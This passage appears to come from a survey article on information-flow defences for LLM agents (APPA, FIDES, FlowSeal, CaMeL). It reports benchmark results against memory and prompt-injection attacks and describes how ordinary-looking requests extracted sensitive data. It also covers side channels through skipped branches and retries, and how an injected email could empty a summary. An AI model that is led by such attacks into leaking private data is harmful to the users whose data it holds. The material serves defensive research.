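APPA did worst at legitimate work on the memory tasks. With the standard prompt, it completed 71 of 150, while the checks-only version of FIDES completed all 150. But that version had no checks between the memory and the user, and with the encouraging prompt it allowed 103 of 150 memory attacks.

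APPA's reply to the objection is convincing for tasks where the agent needs only a few simple facts from an untrusted source. It is less complete for the invoice, because a branch could return an account number that is in the correct format but belongs to the attacker. The company would still have to approve the payment or compare the number with a supplier record it already trusts. Where SPA would refuse, APPA would ask someone, and the outcome would depend on how carefully that person answered.

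Free text is also difficult because a branch can't return it in these fixed fields. To quote a customer's complaint in a report to a manager, an assistant would need either an approval or a trusted program that cleans the text.

### Leaks without an injection

An agent can also leak private data in response to an ordinary request. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied a personal assistant that holds sensitive information and deals with other people on its user's behalf. The attacker is one of those people and asks for help, without hiding instructions in a document.

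Many defences tell the model to get consent before it shares private information. Shim and colleagues found that this can fail when sharing looks like ordinary collaboration, because the model doesn't recognise that it is making a privacy decision. Against one detailed set of consent rules, requests of this kind extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the sensitive items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for earlier attacks.

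FlowSeal runs its check outside the conversation, so the agent can't skip it, however it interprets the request. Sensitive records carry a label naming their owner, and software logs which ones the agent has read. Every time the agent tries to write or share something, the harness looks at the destination. If the recipient isn't already approved or banned, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and classifies it as "safe" or "blocked".

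In simulations, FlowSeal reduced leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% with the best of the other defences. In a smaller test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate under one type of request was 34.7% with an earlier defence and zero with FlowSeal.

Shim and colleagues prove that under FlowSeal, protected information can't reach an unapproved destination unless the separate language model wrongly answers "safe". The check always happens, but its result depends on the model's judgement. If the harness didn't rely on that judgement, it would have to block every message to an unapproved outsider once the agent had read a sensitive record.

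### What a proof covers

The strongest property researchers try to prove is noninterference. An agent has this property if an outsider who sees only its public actions can't tell apart two runs that differ only in their private data.

FIDES has a weaker guarantee than noninterference, covering only direct transfers of data. Suppose an agent books an appointment with a cancer specialist only if a test result is positive. The booking reveals the result even if the agent never sends it, and the guarantee doesn't cover this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because noninterference would largely prevent an agent from taking any public action after reading something private.

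CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues describe two gaps in its tracking. First, CaMeL misses information revealed by a step that a program skips. If a program changes a public value only when an account balance is low, an unchanged value reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL labels the value as secret only when the change happens. Second, the code around CaMeL's checks tries again after a failure. Whether the checks block an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about private data, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

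Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for every program written in it, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. The only leak the guarantee allows is what an outsider may learn from whether a program finishes.

The paper also tests an agent written in this language on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The two successful attacks don't contradict the theorem, because it covers how labelled information moves, not whether every action is what the user wanted.

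Every one of these guarantees also depends on assumptions that a proof can't establish:

- The labels are correct. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced an experimental release of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework, warns that a tool without a label counts as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label an email tool would remove the protection without seeing an error. APPA instead treats missing labels as unknown and blocks a sensitive action if it can't resolve them.
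- The policies are correct and complete. A policy might allow an agent to tell a client which company is for sale and, separately, to share a price. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL can still permit a harmful combination of transfers that are each allowed.
- The harness works as designed, and every tool call goes through it. A destination list has the same weakness, since neither control can stop a leak through a channel that it doesn't cover.
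- Nobody can learn private data through a side channel, such as how long the agent takes to answer. The proofs for FIDES and APPA exclude timing.

CaMeL, FIDES and SPA also assume that the user's own request is trustworthy. The website buttons that Microsoft found and the pasted prompt in Anthropic's internal exercise would both violate this assumption.

A guarantee about tool calls also doesn't ensure that the agent's answers are true. Costa et al. give the example of an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One of the emails could make the isolated model return an empty summary. The agent would still send it to the right person without breaking any rule, and the colleague might conclude there was nothing to report.
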